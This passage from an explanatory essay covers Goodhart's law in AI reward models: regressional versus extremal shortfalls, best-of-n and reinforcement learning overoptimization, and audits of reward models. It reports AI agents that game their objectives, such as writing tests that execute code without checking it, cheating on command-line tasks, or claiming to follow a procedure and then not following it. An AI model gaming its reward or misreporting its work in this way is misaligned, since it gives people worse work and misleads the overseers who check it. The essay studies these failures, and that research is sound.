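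Actual Balance assumes much of what it is supposed to explain, but it turns a theorem about compact sets into a question one can ask about a particular case. It is also stricter than necessary. In the recommendation example, a world with no content diversity could still reach a true value of 17.3 if the other three attributes shared the resources equally. That is above the starting value of 16, so Actual Balance fails, yet optimising the proxy still lowers the true value to 14.1. Optimisation minimises all the omitted features together, so it is enough that minimising them all would be worse than the present.

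Neth mainly considers proxies that leave something out, as do Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Cross and colleagues show that a proxy covering everything can still fail by weighing things wrongly. In their example, an agent running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. In their model, a proxy that covers everything always leads to the frontier, where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another, but some proxy of this kind leads to the worst point on that frontier.

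This matters more the further the weights are from correct. In Neth's example, a proxy that counts x twice as much as y leads to a true value of 6.5, close to the maximum of 6.6. A proxy that counts x ten times as much leads to 5.0, which is worse than leaving both features at their starting value of 3. Including every attribute at roughly the right weight therefore avoids most of the loss in this case, though it would help less if the frontier were flatter.

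In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, one attribute can always be reduced without changing the others, and doing so always frees resources. This assumption deserves more suspicion than it has received, because many real goods support each other. A website whose users are miserable may eventually lose them and the advertising revenue they bring. If the measured attributes depend on the omitted ones, a system that maximises the proxy has to preserve the omitted ones, but only as far as the proxy requires, which may be much less than people want.

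The theorems also describe only the end point of optimisation. Neth notes that they give no rate, so the decline could begin after a day or a century. A system that never gets close to the proxy's maximum may do only good, as in the first half of the recommendation example.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two changes that would reverse their result. In the first, the system must leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are. Every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true value, and the recommendation system would stop at 19.5, just short of the best possible 20. In the second, people regularly replace the proxy with one made of the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. This guarantees improvement until the highest sensitivities are equal, as long as the system changes the world slowly enough between updates and never wastes resources. If it can waste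 them, the only guarantee against loss is to switch it off at once. Combining the two changes leads to the best possible state in their model, if people choose the proxy attributes suitably at each step. But someone must then monitor or protect the attributes that the proxy omitted, which were often left out because they were hard to measure.

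## How can one tell a regressional shortfall from an extremal break?

The winner of a selection usually has a lower true value than its proxy score, whether the cause is regressional or extremal, so one can't tell the cause from the gap alone. The table compares the two causes in their simplest forms, with normal errors in the regressional case.

| | Regressional | Extremal |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Selecting high scores also selects large errors | The relation between proxy and true value is different at high scores |
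| Average true value plotted against proxy score | Stays on the line that fits ordinary cases | Leaves that line and may turn downwards |
| What more ordinary data would reveal | The slope of the line, and so the size of the shortfall | A gentle bend at best, and nothing about a break beyond the data |
| Remedy | Lower the estimate, or find a more accurate proxy | Stop at less extreme scores, or collect data from the extreme |

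The regressional shortfall grows in proportion to the score, so the line that fits ordinary cases differs from V = U. Someone who compares winners' true values with their scores will therefore find a gap that widens as scores rise, even in regular data, and may wrongly conclude that the proxy has broken. The correlation among the winners can also mislead, because it falls even when they lie around the same line as everyone else.

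*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference to that between interpolation (estimating within the range of one's data) and extrapolation (estimating beyond it). For the regressional kind, it recommends "just use Bayes". If the proxy and true value are jointly normal, this means multiplying the standardised proxy score by their correlation, ρ, to estimate the standardised true value. Bayesian reasoning can also handle the extremal kind in principle, but only if the reasoner already assigns realistic probabilities to the ways the relation might change.

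New data from the extreme helps mainly with extremal breaks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider developers who periodically retrain a reward model on fresh human feedback while they optimise an AI system against it. In their formula, retraining improves only the term they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart and leaves the regressional term unchanged. They calculated this result rather than testing it experimentally, and they assumed that the coefficients stay the same with each retraining. If the extra data also made the reward model less noisy, the regressional shortfall would shrink too.

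### Testing the high scorers

An evaluator can fit a line to ordinary cases for which both the proxy and the true value have been assessed, then extend it to predict the true values of high scorers. Assessing some high scorers independently then shows whether their true values lie around the line, as expected from regression alone, or below it, which suggests an extremal break. Developers can audit a reward model this way if people label a sample of its highest-scoring outputs.

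A second proxy can stand in for the true value if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends optimising with one proxy and using another to estimate the winner's true value, as machine learning researchers do when they set aside data for testing. Random error in the second proxy widens the scatter without shifting the average, but error shared with the first shifts the average and can hide a break, because both proxies then overrate the same candidates.

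The truncated normal cloud from the previous section, with ρ = 0.8 and a boundary at a distance of 5, is hard to distinguish from an unbounded cloud with the same correlation at U = 3, but much easier at U = 4.5. At U = 3, both have an average true value of about 2.4, and the boundary excludes only one candidate in 260. At U = 4.5, the regression line predicts a true value of 3.6, while the boundary limits true values to at most 2.2. Fewer than 1% of candidates at U = 4.5 in the unbounded cloud would have a true value that low, so one accurate measurement there is nearly enough to tell the two clouds apart.

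The next table shows how many candidates one would have to measure at each score for an 80% chance of detecting the boundary, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Proxy score | Average true value predicted | Average true value with the boundary | Measurements needed | Candidates who score at least this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.40 | 2.39 | 47,000 | 1 in 800 |
| 3.5 | 2.80 | 2.68 | 150 | 1 in 6,300 |
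| 3.9 | 3.12 | 2.65 | 8 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 4.5 | 3.60 | 1.98 | 1 | 1 in 140 million |

The most informative cases are the hardest to find. A chooser with 10,000 candidates can expect only one or two to score above 3.5. Two measurements at that score fix the average to within about 0.85 either way, which is too imprecise to detect a gap of 0.12. Looking between 3.5 and 4 is most efficient and would take a pool of under a million, but the chooser can't know this without already knowing where the boundary is.

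The line is also uncertain. If the chooser fits it to 10,000 ordinary cases, it predicts the average at 4.5 to within about 0.06, but with only 100 cases the margin is about 0.55. A few high scorers far below a well-fitted line are therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, while a few on the line are only weak evidence that the relationship still holds, and even weaker evidence that it holds at scores higher than their own.

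In this example, the proxy scores alone provide a clue. Among a million candidates, an unbounded cloud would have three or four scores above 4.5, while the bounded cloud almost certainly has none. This clue is available only when the cause of the break also makes high scores rarer and the chooser has good reason to expect normally distributed scores.

### When high scorers fall below the line

High scorers can fall below the line without an extremal break, because a straight line assumes well-behaved errors. With normal errors, the average true value rises steadily with the proxy score, but in experiments on reward models by Gao and colleagues it rose and then fell. They infer that either the errors were not normal or a Goodhart effect other than the regressional one was present, and they expect that extremal Goodhart was mainly responsible. Optimisation moves an AI system's outputs away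 from the ones the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

That explanation is plausible, but a rise and fall isn't enough to establish it. A rare, independent error of ten units, like the clerk's mistyped digit in an earlier section, produces the same pattern. Two further checks can help distinguish the explanations.

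One way to tell them apart is to measure the proxy again. An extreme height caused by a typing mistake will probably disappear on the second attempt, whereas Robert Wadlow would still have measured 8 feet 11 inches. This works only if each measurement has a new, independent error. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so developers would need a second reward model trained on different data.

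The other way is to compare the high scorers with the whole population. Independent error can't make selection worse than a random choice, so if the candidates above a threshold have a lower average true value than the population, by more than chance would explain, their errors must depend on their true values. The comparison must include everyone above the threshold, because a narrow band of scores can mislead. In the example with the ten-unit error, practically every candidate who scores 7 has a true value of −3, even though the error is independent.

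### Where heavy-tailed error belongs

Garrabrant claims in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that someone who faces only regressional Goodhart should still choose the option with the highest proxy score. But his definition requires only that the proxy equal the true value plus noise, and the claim is false for some kinds of noise. Suppose true values are standard normal and the noise is independent of them and follows a Cauchy distribution, with half of its values between −0.1 and 0.1. An option that scores 2 then has an expected true value of 1.7, while one that scores 10 has an expected value of 0.2.

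If the definition covers every independent error, it can't guarantee that the top scorer is the best bet, and the regressional kind can't be described as the most benign. That guarantee requires excluding some errors. For independent errors, a sufficient condition is that the logarithm of the error's density is concave, meaning that its graph never curves upwards. Normal, uniform and exponential errors meet this condition, and heavy-tailed errors don't.

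Researchers differ on whether heavy-tailed error is regressional or extremal. Thomas and Kwa treat it as regressional, as the title *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* indicates. In a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa explains that they wanted to study the regressional kind, which naturally led them to assume independence, although he thinks the extremal kind is more important overall. Manheim and Garrabrant use normal noise in their regressional model. When an ignored cause adds error with a different distribution from the one the chooser assumed, they call the result model insufficiency, a form of extremal Goodhart. On that view, heavy-tailed error is extremal for a chooser who expected normal error.

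The wider definition seems better because it classifies a shortfall by how the scores arise rather than by what the chooser believed, and it makes the remedy clearer. Taking the median of several measurements with independent Cauchy errors reduces the error, while averaging them does not. Neither would help with a proxy that is measured accurately but has stopped tracking the true value. Under this definition, however, a regressional shortfall isn't necessarily harmless. Requiring the error to be independent of the true value also makes some cases hard to classify, such as light-tailed noise that affects only mediocre candidates. That noise depends on the true value but involves no change of regime at high scores.

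### Is the regressional kind Goodhart's law at all?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* uses an example to support its objection to the regressional kind. Suppose that basketball players' average ability rises with height across the whole range. Height is then an imperfect measure of ability even before anyone selects on it, and it gets no worse at the upper end. The correlation usually falls among tall players alone, but the author doubts that Garrabrant meant this.

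The author then considers whether to widen Goodhart's law to include the regressional shortfall. The broader version is that attempts to optimise a goal using only an imperfect proxy will often fail. The narrower version counts only failures beyond the irreducible error that comes from an imperfect correlation. The author prefers the narrower version because the law's name suggests that something has gone unexpectedly wrong, but concedes that the regressional shortfall might still qualify if people expect highly correlated measures to agree at the top more than they do.

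The narrower definition of Goodhart's law, which excludes the shortfall expected from irreducible error, fits the test on high scorers well. The fitted line already accounts for that error, so only a result below the line would count as Goodhart's law. A shortfall caused by heavy-tailed error would then count, even though its cause is regressional, while one caused by normal error would not.

Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had already admitted or addressed many of these points. The paper does say that its categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed. But it defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, even though nothing collapses in its own model of the regressional kind, and Manheim's reply doesn't resolve this tension. In his original post, Garrabrant had named the adversarial kind, in which others exploit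 the proxy, as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's law.

### Sorting by the chooser's mistake

In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz classifies failures by what the chooser misunderstood about a causal diagram, a chart of which variables influence which others. A structural error is a mistake about which influences exist, such as treating a symptom of a disease as its cause. A functional error is a mistake about the form of an influence, and extremal Goodhart is a special case of it. A calibration error is a mistake about the random part, such as assuming accident severities are thin-tailed when they are fat-tailed.

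Classifying cases by the chooser's mistake separates misjudging how heavy the proxy's tail is from missing a change in the relation between proxy and true value at extreme scores. The two cases look the same on a graph of true value against proxy score. A chooser who knew about the heavy tail would stop at the right threshold, and so would make no error under this classification. But a heavy-tailed proxy is less useful even to someone who understands it perfectly, and the classification leaves out that loss.

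The typology works less well for the regressional kind. Mateusz places it where an intervention raises the measurement without going through the target, and says the noise can't be one of the diagram's random variables. That fits a school that teaches to the test, but is a poorer fit for an employer who picks from a fixed set of applicants and doesn't intervene on anything. Mateusz also regards misjudged noise as fairly mild when it simply adds to the target, because it doesn't change which action is best. But when the noise is in the measurement, as in the Cauchy example, its tail can determine whether a score of 2 or a score of 10 is the better choice.

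### How the words have drifted

Recent papers on AI often use Garrabrant's terms in another sense. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026), which describes a small model that detects when AI agents cheat on command-line tasks, restates the taxonomy to classify the cheating. It calls a failure regressional if the correlation between proxy and true objective weakens under optimisation pressure, and extremal if optimisation past some threshold makes the true outcome worse. Its example of an extremal failure is an agent that is told to maximise test coverage and writes tests that run every line of code without checking whether it works.

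These definitions classify failures by severity rather than cause, so several cases change category. In the truncated cloud, the average true value is already below the line at a score of 3.5 but is still rising. Garrabrant would call this extremal, but under the newer definitions it is regressional. The ten-unit error changes from regressional to extremal, because harder selection on that proxy eventually lowers true value even though the relation between them never changes.

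*The Compliance Gap* (2026) studies AI systems that promise to follow a procedure and then don't, for example by saying they will read files one at a time and then reading them in a batch. Nine human raters could not reliably tell the two behaviours apart from the text alone. The paper cites Manheim and Garrabrant for describing regressional Goodhart as a correlation that "breaks at the optimum", but this is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. A reward based only on the text omits something people care about, and Gao and colleagues discuss omissions of this sort under extremal Goodhart.

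The original papers make this confusion possible. Majka and El-Mhamdi observe that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished the cases without fully formalising them, and the word "collapse" in the general definition can lead readers to look for a broken correlation in every category. The difference matters in practice because each kind calls for a different remedy, as Belenky and colleagues themselves say. In their regressional example, an agent told to "make it fast" pursues speed so hard that the code becomes unmaintainable. An engineer who followed Garrabrant's advice for the regressional kind would still choose the fastest program and merely expect a little less of it, when a slower one would be better.

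## How does the gap grow in AI systems as selection gets harder?

When the proxy is a reward model, researchers can generate thousands of candidates, vary how strictly they select among them, and compare each winner's score with a separate measure of its quality. In most of the experiments described here, quality rose at first as selection got stricter. In some it then levelled off or fell, and with a few reward models it fell from the start.

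### Measuring selection pressure

The number of candidates measures selection pressure in best-of-n selection, but it doesn't apply to a model changed by training. Researchers therefore often use KL divergence, which measures how much the new distribution of outputs differs from the original. It is the average, over outputs from the new distribution, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, measured in nats. If a system always returns an output that the original model produced once in 1,000 attempts, the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

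For best-of-n, the calculation needs only ranks. Let u be a candidate's percentile on the proxy, written as a fraction between 0 and 1. A random candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the winner among n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the winner, ln u averages −1/n, so the divergence is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 1.4 nats for 10 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 12.8 for a million. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, credits the formula to Beirami and colleagues, who proved that it is an upper bound. The true figure is lower when the original model often produces the same output twice. For example, if the output with the highest score has a probability of 1 in 200, best-of-n cannot move more than ln 200, or 5.3 nats, from the original model, however many candidates it draws.

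### A model with five outputs

Wahi also works through a case small enough to calculate exactly, in which a model can produce only five outputs and a scorer overrates the two rarest.

| Output | Probability | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The correlation between proxy and true value is 0.93 because the scorer is nearly right about the 96% of outputs that are a, b or c. An output wins best-of-n if it is among the candidates and no candidate scores higher. The averages below are calculated from each output's probability of winning.

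| Candidates (n) | Winner's average proxy score | Winner's average true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The proxy score rises steadily as candidates are added, but true value peaks at eight. With 100 candidates, the winner is worse on average than a random output, although its proxy score is more than three times as high.

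A gentler method than best-of-n does less damage with the same scorer. Wahi multiplies each output's probability by exp(λ × proxy score), where a larger λ means stronger optimisation. True value peaks at about 0.67 and is still 0.40 at λ = 20, the strongest setting Wahi tries. Output e scores only 0.08 higher than output d on the proxy, so d remains more common than e even at that setting. Best-of-n selects e whenever it appears, however small its lead.

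Wahi's other scorer makes its largest mistake on the most common output, giving a score of 0.90 to output a, which is worthless. True value falls from 0.31 to 0.18 with two candidates and 0.05 with four. This scorer would be easier to detect than the first because its correlation with true value is −0.43 before any selection.

### The gold scorer

Researchers had often seen reward models fail under strong optimisation before Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements to measure it carefully would have been expensive, so they replaced the humans with a large, fixed reward model that they called the gold standard. This model labelled the training data for the proxy reward models. It later scored outputs that were either selected using those proxies or produced by models trained to score highly on them.

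They applied pressure in two ways. One was best-of-n. The other was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gain in gold score over the original model followed different curves for the two methods:

- for best-of-n, d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, d(α − β ln d)

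The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data separately for each method. Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model and that the fitted curves predicted results accurately.

The square root makes sense given the normal case, where the winner's expected true value grows roughly as √(2 ln n). Since ln n is about one more than the KL divergence, the gain is nearly proportional to d. The term αd describes this kind of growth, and the subtracted term describes how far the gold score falls behind it.

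For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the score peaked at 100 candidates, for instance, it would take about five million to lose the whole gain. For reinforcement learning, the KL divergence grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, between the peak and the return to the starting level, so the decline is more gradual.

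This agrees with the finding of Gao and colleagues that reinforcement learning both improves and worsens the gold score more slowly per nat than best-of-n does. One reason is that training can change a model in ways that have nothing to do with the proxy score. Suppose it makes the model open every answer with a phrase that doesn't affect the proxy score and that the original model used once in 1,000 answers. This adds 6.9 nats of divergence. Best-of-n avoids such changes because it changes an output's probability only according to its rank on the proxy.

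When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked similar. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how dangerous different methods are. A model 10 nats from its starting point may be heavily optimized for the proxy or hardly at all, depending on what the training changed.

When the model being optimised was larger, it started out better and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was very similar, and the gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence. Adding a penalty for KL divergence during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score that a model could reach at a given divergence, but didn't measurably improve its gold score there.

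*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later extended these measurements to algorithms that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. These algorithms can also lose quality when optimisation goes too far.

### How often can the curve turn?

Gao and colleagues fitted curves with a single peak. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that true value changes direction at most once as selection gets harder. Their result covers best-of-n and several related methods, for any true value with upper and lower limits. It allows true value to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If they are right, a developer using best-of-n who sees quality rise and then begin to fall can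 stop raising n, because a larger n won't give a better result.

The claim is too broad. Let Q(u) be the average true value of candidates at percentile u on the proxy. The average true value of the best of n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) nuⁿ⁻¹ du,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Now take Q(u) = u − u²⁰ + u⁴⁰⁰. True value rises with the proxy up to about the 85th percentile, falls until about the 99th, and recovers at the very top. Integrating each term gives

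V(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 20) + n/(n + 400).

True value is 0.45 for a single candidate, 0.65 for five, 0.35 for 85 and 0.73 for 1,000. Because it rises, falls and rises again, a developer who stopped adding candidates after the first peak would miss the higher value at 1,000. Khalaf and colleagues give a rule for predicting the shape of this curve from the slope of Q at its two ends. Both slopes are positive here, so the rule wrongly predicts steady improvement.

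The proof misapplies a theorem about sign changes. The theorem requires one fixed function averaged over distributions that shift with n, but in the proof the function also changes with n.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a corrected version in *Whether or Where?*. The curve of true value against n (V) can't have more turning points than the curve of true value against proxy percentile (Q). If Q always rises, so does V, and if Q has one peak, V has at most one. V can have fewer turning points than Q because best-of-n averages over a range of percentiles, which can smooth out a turn. The conclusion of Khalaf and colleagues therefore holds when Q has at most one turning point, which is plausible for many reward models but has to be checked.

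Experiments by Khalaf and colleagues did produce the familiar rise and fall. In one, a small language model wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt, and a reward model of the same size scored them. The researchers set the true value equal to this score except among the top few percent, where they made it decline as the score rose. With the top 5% reversed, the highest-scoring of n responses is more likely than not to come from the reversed region once n reaches 14. Because the researchers built in the decline, the experiment confirms the arithmetic of selection but can't show how real reward models behave.

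Khalaf and colleagues ran a more realistic test with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The gold scorer was AlpacaRM, a reward model that other researchers had trained on human preferences. They trained much smaller proxies, with 44 million parameters, on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labeled according to AlpacaRM's scores. In half the conditions, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. With some proxies, the gold score rose and then fell as n grew. When a proxy's scores disagreed with the gold scores throughout, the best policy was not to select at all.

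### Right answers against wrong ones

Computers can check the answers to many mathematics and programming tasks, so researchers can compare reward model scores with correctness instead of a gold score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n on such tasks as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

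Suppose correct and wrong answers each have normally distributed scores, and a system selects the highest-scoring candidate. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy if correct answers have the higher mean. With enough candidates, the selected answer almost always comes from the group with the larger standard deviation. So if correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, accuracy first rises and eventually falls towards zero as the number of candidates grows.

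Yano and colleagues estimate when wrong answers catch up. Let μ be the mean score, σ the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. By the √(2 ln n) approximation for the highest of n normal scores, the two kinds are level when

μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n).

Solving for n gives

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads differ by 0.3, n* is about 260. This number is very sensitive to the difference between the spreads. It rises to about 270,000 if that difference is 0.2 and falls to 23 if it is 0.4.

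Yano and colleagues point out that n* is an approximate crossover, not the exact best number of candidates, though they report that the two agreed well in their simulations. The two can also be far apart. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, wrong answers have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.7. Numerical integration gives these accuracies.

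| Candidates (n) | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 15 | 77% |
| 100 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 40% |

Accuracy peaks near 15 candidates, long before n*, so someone who used n* as a stopping point here would go well past the best n. The ratio of correct to wrong answers is highest at scores near 2, where it is almost four to one. Larger pools produce winners with higher scores than that, so accuracy starts to fall while most winners are still correct. Wrong answers win more than half the time only beyond about 3,400 candidates, because √(2 ln n) overstates the top scores in pools of ordinary size.

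Although the scores in this example are normally distributed, the earlier result that independent normal errors never make harder selection harmful doesn't apply, because the errors here depend on the true value. Wrong answers have more widely scattered scores than right ones. If both had the same spread, accuracy would rise towards 100% as selection got harder, although more slowly than with a perfect checker. With standard deviations of 1 and means one unit apart, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers would still be wrong about 3% of the time. A perfect checker would fail only if all 1,000 answers were wrong.

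To see how real scores are distributed, Yano and colleagues used a public collection with 10,000 answers to each problem. It includes 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, from three mathematics benchmarks and one competitive programming benchmark. They scored the answers with six reward models and simulated each value of n 1,000 times. Correct answers usually had a higher mean score than wrong ones, including 89% of the time in one breakdown by problem. The scores of wrong answers were often more spread out, though one of the six reward models was the main exception.

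Accuracy often rose more slowly than it would have with a perfect checker. In some settings it levelled off, and in others it fell. Declines were especially common with the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. This supports the idea that the outcome depends on how the upper tails of the scores for right and wrong answers compare. But a larger spread in the scores of wrong answers doesn't by itself predict a visible decline, because the decline may begin after ten candidates or only after too many to draw in practice, depending on the mean scores.

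### Auditing the top scorers

Gui and colleagues propose measuring the top of Q directly. An evaluator generates a pool of answers to each problem, ranks them with the reward model, checks which are correct, and compares the accuracy of the highest-ranked answers with that of the whole pool. If the top group is less accurate than the pool, strong selection is worse than picking at random. The audit depends only on the ranking, not on the scale of the scores.

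Concentrating on the top scores is important because strong selection picks almost entirely from them. With 64 candidates, almost half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores. When one more candidate is added to a pool of n, the change in the average depends only on Q near percentile 1 − 1/n.

Gui and colleagues ran their main test of existing reward models on public data with 32 answers per problem from each of four language models. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks covering mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, programming, and following instructions. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the reward model's top four answers out of 32 were on average at least as accurate as the pool. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, the programming benchmark.

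| Reward model on MBPP+ | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 |

Only Eurus-RM-7B showed a clear rise and fall. The other three reward models in the table did harm as soon as they had more than one option to choose from. The evidence of harm was weaker for the remaining two exceptions. Nemotron-340B is much larger than the others, so size alone did not protect against harm. Gui and colleagues found that the risk depended on which reward model was paired with which language model, but they could not establish which features of the bad programs caused the high scores.

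They also generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of the curves showed a statistically clear decline up to n = 256. Removing the question changed this in one case, a reward model from the Tulu 3 family on the MATH-500 benchmark. Its accuracy peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, then fell 6 percentage points by n = 256. The accuracy of the 1% of answers it scored highest went from 5.4 points above the pool average to 3.1 points below.

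The change of format, and not just the missing question, may have contributed to the reward model's failure. When the researchers kept the normal conversation format and masked only the question, the clear decline disappeared, and the top 1% was again 4.9 points above average. Giving the model the wrong question produced no statistically clear decline either. This matters for developers because a scorer that passes an audit in one format may fail in another.

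The audit was good at identifying where a limit on n would help. Gui and colleagues split the problems for each combination in half, audited one half, and used the other to test whether lowering n raised accuracy. It clearly did in nine of 130 tests. Given a random test from these nine and another from the remaining 121, the audit rated the first as riskier 98% of the time. The figure was 97% for ordinary ranking accuracy, a difference that chance could explain, and only 36% for the spread of the scores, which is worse than guessing. An ordinary benchmark may therefore be enough to spot a risky reward model. The audit's main advantage is that it also indicates the values of n at which trouble begins.

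Gui and colleagues found harm in few combinations, whereas Yano and colleagues found conditions for it in many. The results are compatible because Gui and colleagues used public data with 32 answers per problem and averaged over all the problems in a task, while Yano and colleagues drew on pools of 10,000 answers and looked at individual problems. An average can rise even if selection leads to worse answers on some problems, and a curve that rises up to 32 answers may fall with more.

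Good results in a pool of one size don't rule out a decline in larger pools. A fault in the top 0.1% of scores can change the average result by at most about 3% of the range of true values at n = 32, but by up to about 63% at n = 1,000. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the error followed a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom. Its tail is heavy enough that the average must eventually fall back to its starting value, but accuracy was still rising at n = 512.

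### What a stand-in can't show

In the experiments with a gold scorer, the proxy is trained on the gold scorer's labels, so comparing the two measures only the error introduced by that training. The comparison leaves out the gold scorer's own errors in predicting what people want, which the proxy also learns. If both overrate long answers, for example, both scores can rise while people like the answers less. Although a falling gold score shows that the two scorers have diverged, people may still disapprove of the answers when it rises. The size of the gap between the scorers also doesn't show how far either has moved from human judgement.

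Strong selection makes this worse. The selected outputs are unusual for the gold scorer too, so it may be least accurate where the experiment relies on it most. A larger gold scorer may help, but only human judgements of the selected outputs could confirm that.

Checking for correctness avoids some of these problems, because a mathematical answer is right whatever score a reward model gives it. But the checks are narrow. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same result to careful reasoning and to a lucky guess with an invented explanation. Tests for a program likewise cover only some of its requirements. If selection favours answers that pass the check for the wrong reasons, measured accuracy can rise while the quality of the work falls.

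Most uses of reward models also involve open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or writing an essay, where no such check exists. Yano and colleagues leave these to future research. In one case that Wahi reports, a prompt revised to please an AI judge raised the share of explanations that the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects, which the developers measured separately, did not change. Two measurements, one before the revision and one after, are too few to show how true value varies with pressure. But without the separate measure of precision, the developers would have had no sign that the improvement was superficial.

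## How hard should one select, and how can the loss be limited?

Someone who knows how a proxy's errors behave can correct for them and keep selecting hard. Someone who knows less can limit the loss by selecting less strictly, but also gives up some of the gain.

### Correcting the score

Shrinkage replaces each candidate's score with the candidate's expected true value given that score. Smith and Winkler recommend it as the remedy for the optimizer's curse. If true values are normal with mean m, and each score equals the true value plus independent normal noise, the expected true value is

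m + ρ²(U − m),

where ρ² is the share of the score's variance that comes from true value. When all scores are equally reliable, this leaves the ranking unchanged, so the chooser picks the same candidate but expects less.

When two options are measured with unequal reliability, the one with the lower score can be the better choice, as with the two charities earlier. Suppose that ability among job applicants averages 100, with a standard deviation of 15. One applicant scores 130 on a short test whose error also has a standard deviation of 15, so ρ² is 0.5. Another scores 124 on a longer test whose error has a standard deviation of 5, so ρ² is 0.9. The first applicant's expected ability is 115, and the second's is 121.6.

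This reversal depends on the applicant pool. In a stronger pool with a mean of 120 and the same spread, their expected abilities would be 125 and 123.6, and the higher scorer would again be the better choice. The chooser therefore needs to know the mean and spread of true values as well as the size of each test's error. Testing the same people twice gives an estimate of the error if the errors in the two sittings are independent.

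With other error distributions, correcting the scores can change the ranking even when every candidate takes the same test. In the earlier example of the mistyped digit, one score in 1,000 is ten units too high. Someone who knew this could infer that a score below about 5.7 is probably right. Picking the highest score below 5.7 among 1,000 candidates gives an average true value of about 3.2, compared with 1.37 for picking the top scorer. A chooser who knows about the error can therefore do better without selecting less strictly.

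Shrinkage corrects only the regressional shortfall, since a formula fitted to ordinary cases makes no allowance for an extremal break.

### Estimating with a second proxy

Someone who doesn't know the error distribution can still estimate the winner's true value with a second proxy, as *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends. Suppose the true value and the errors of both proxies all have a standard deviation of 1. The top scorer among 1,000 candidates on the first proxy has an expected score of 4.58 and an expected true value of 2.29. If the second proxy's errors are independent of the first's, the winner's score on the second proxy also averages 2.29, because choosing by the first proxy doesn't favour candidates whose second score is too high.

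If the two proxies share half of their error variance, the winner's second score averages 3.44 instead, and rescoring detects only half of the overestimate. If their errors are identical, the second score averages 4.58 and rescoring detects none of it. Two reward models trained on the same human judgements will probably share some errors, and we can't tell how many from their scores alone.

An independent second proxy can reveal a shortfall of either kind. It doesn't improve the winner, but developers can use it to choose n, the number of candidates to draw, by raising n until the winners' average score on the second proxy stops rising.

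They could also average the two proxies and choose the option with the highest average. In this example, that raises the winner's expected true value from 2.29 to 2.65, but it leaves no independent estimate of how good the winner is. Developers lose that independent estimate more gradually when they try many settings and keep the one that the second proxy rates highest, because they are then selecting on its errors too.

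### Picking at random from the top

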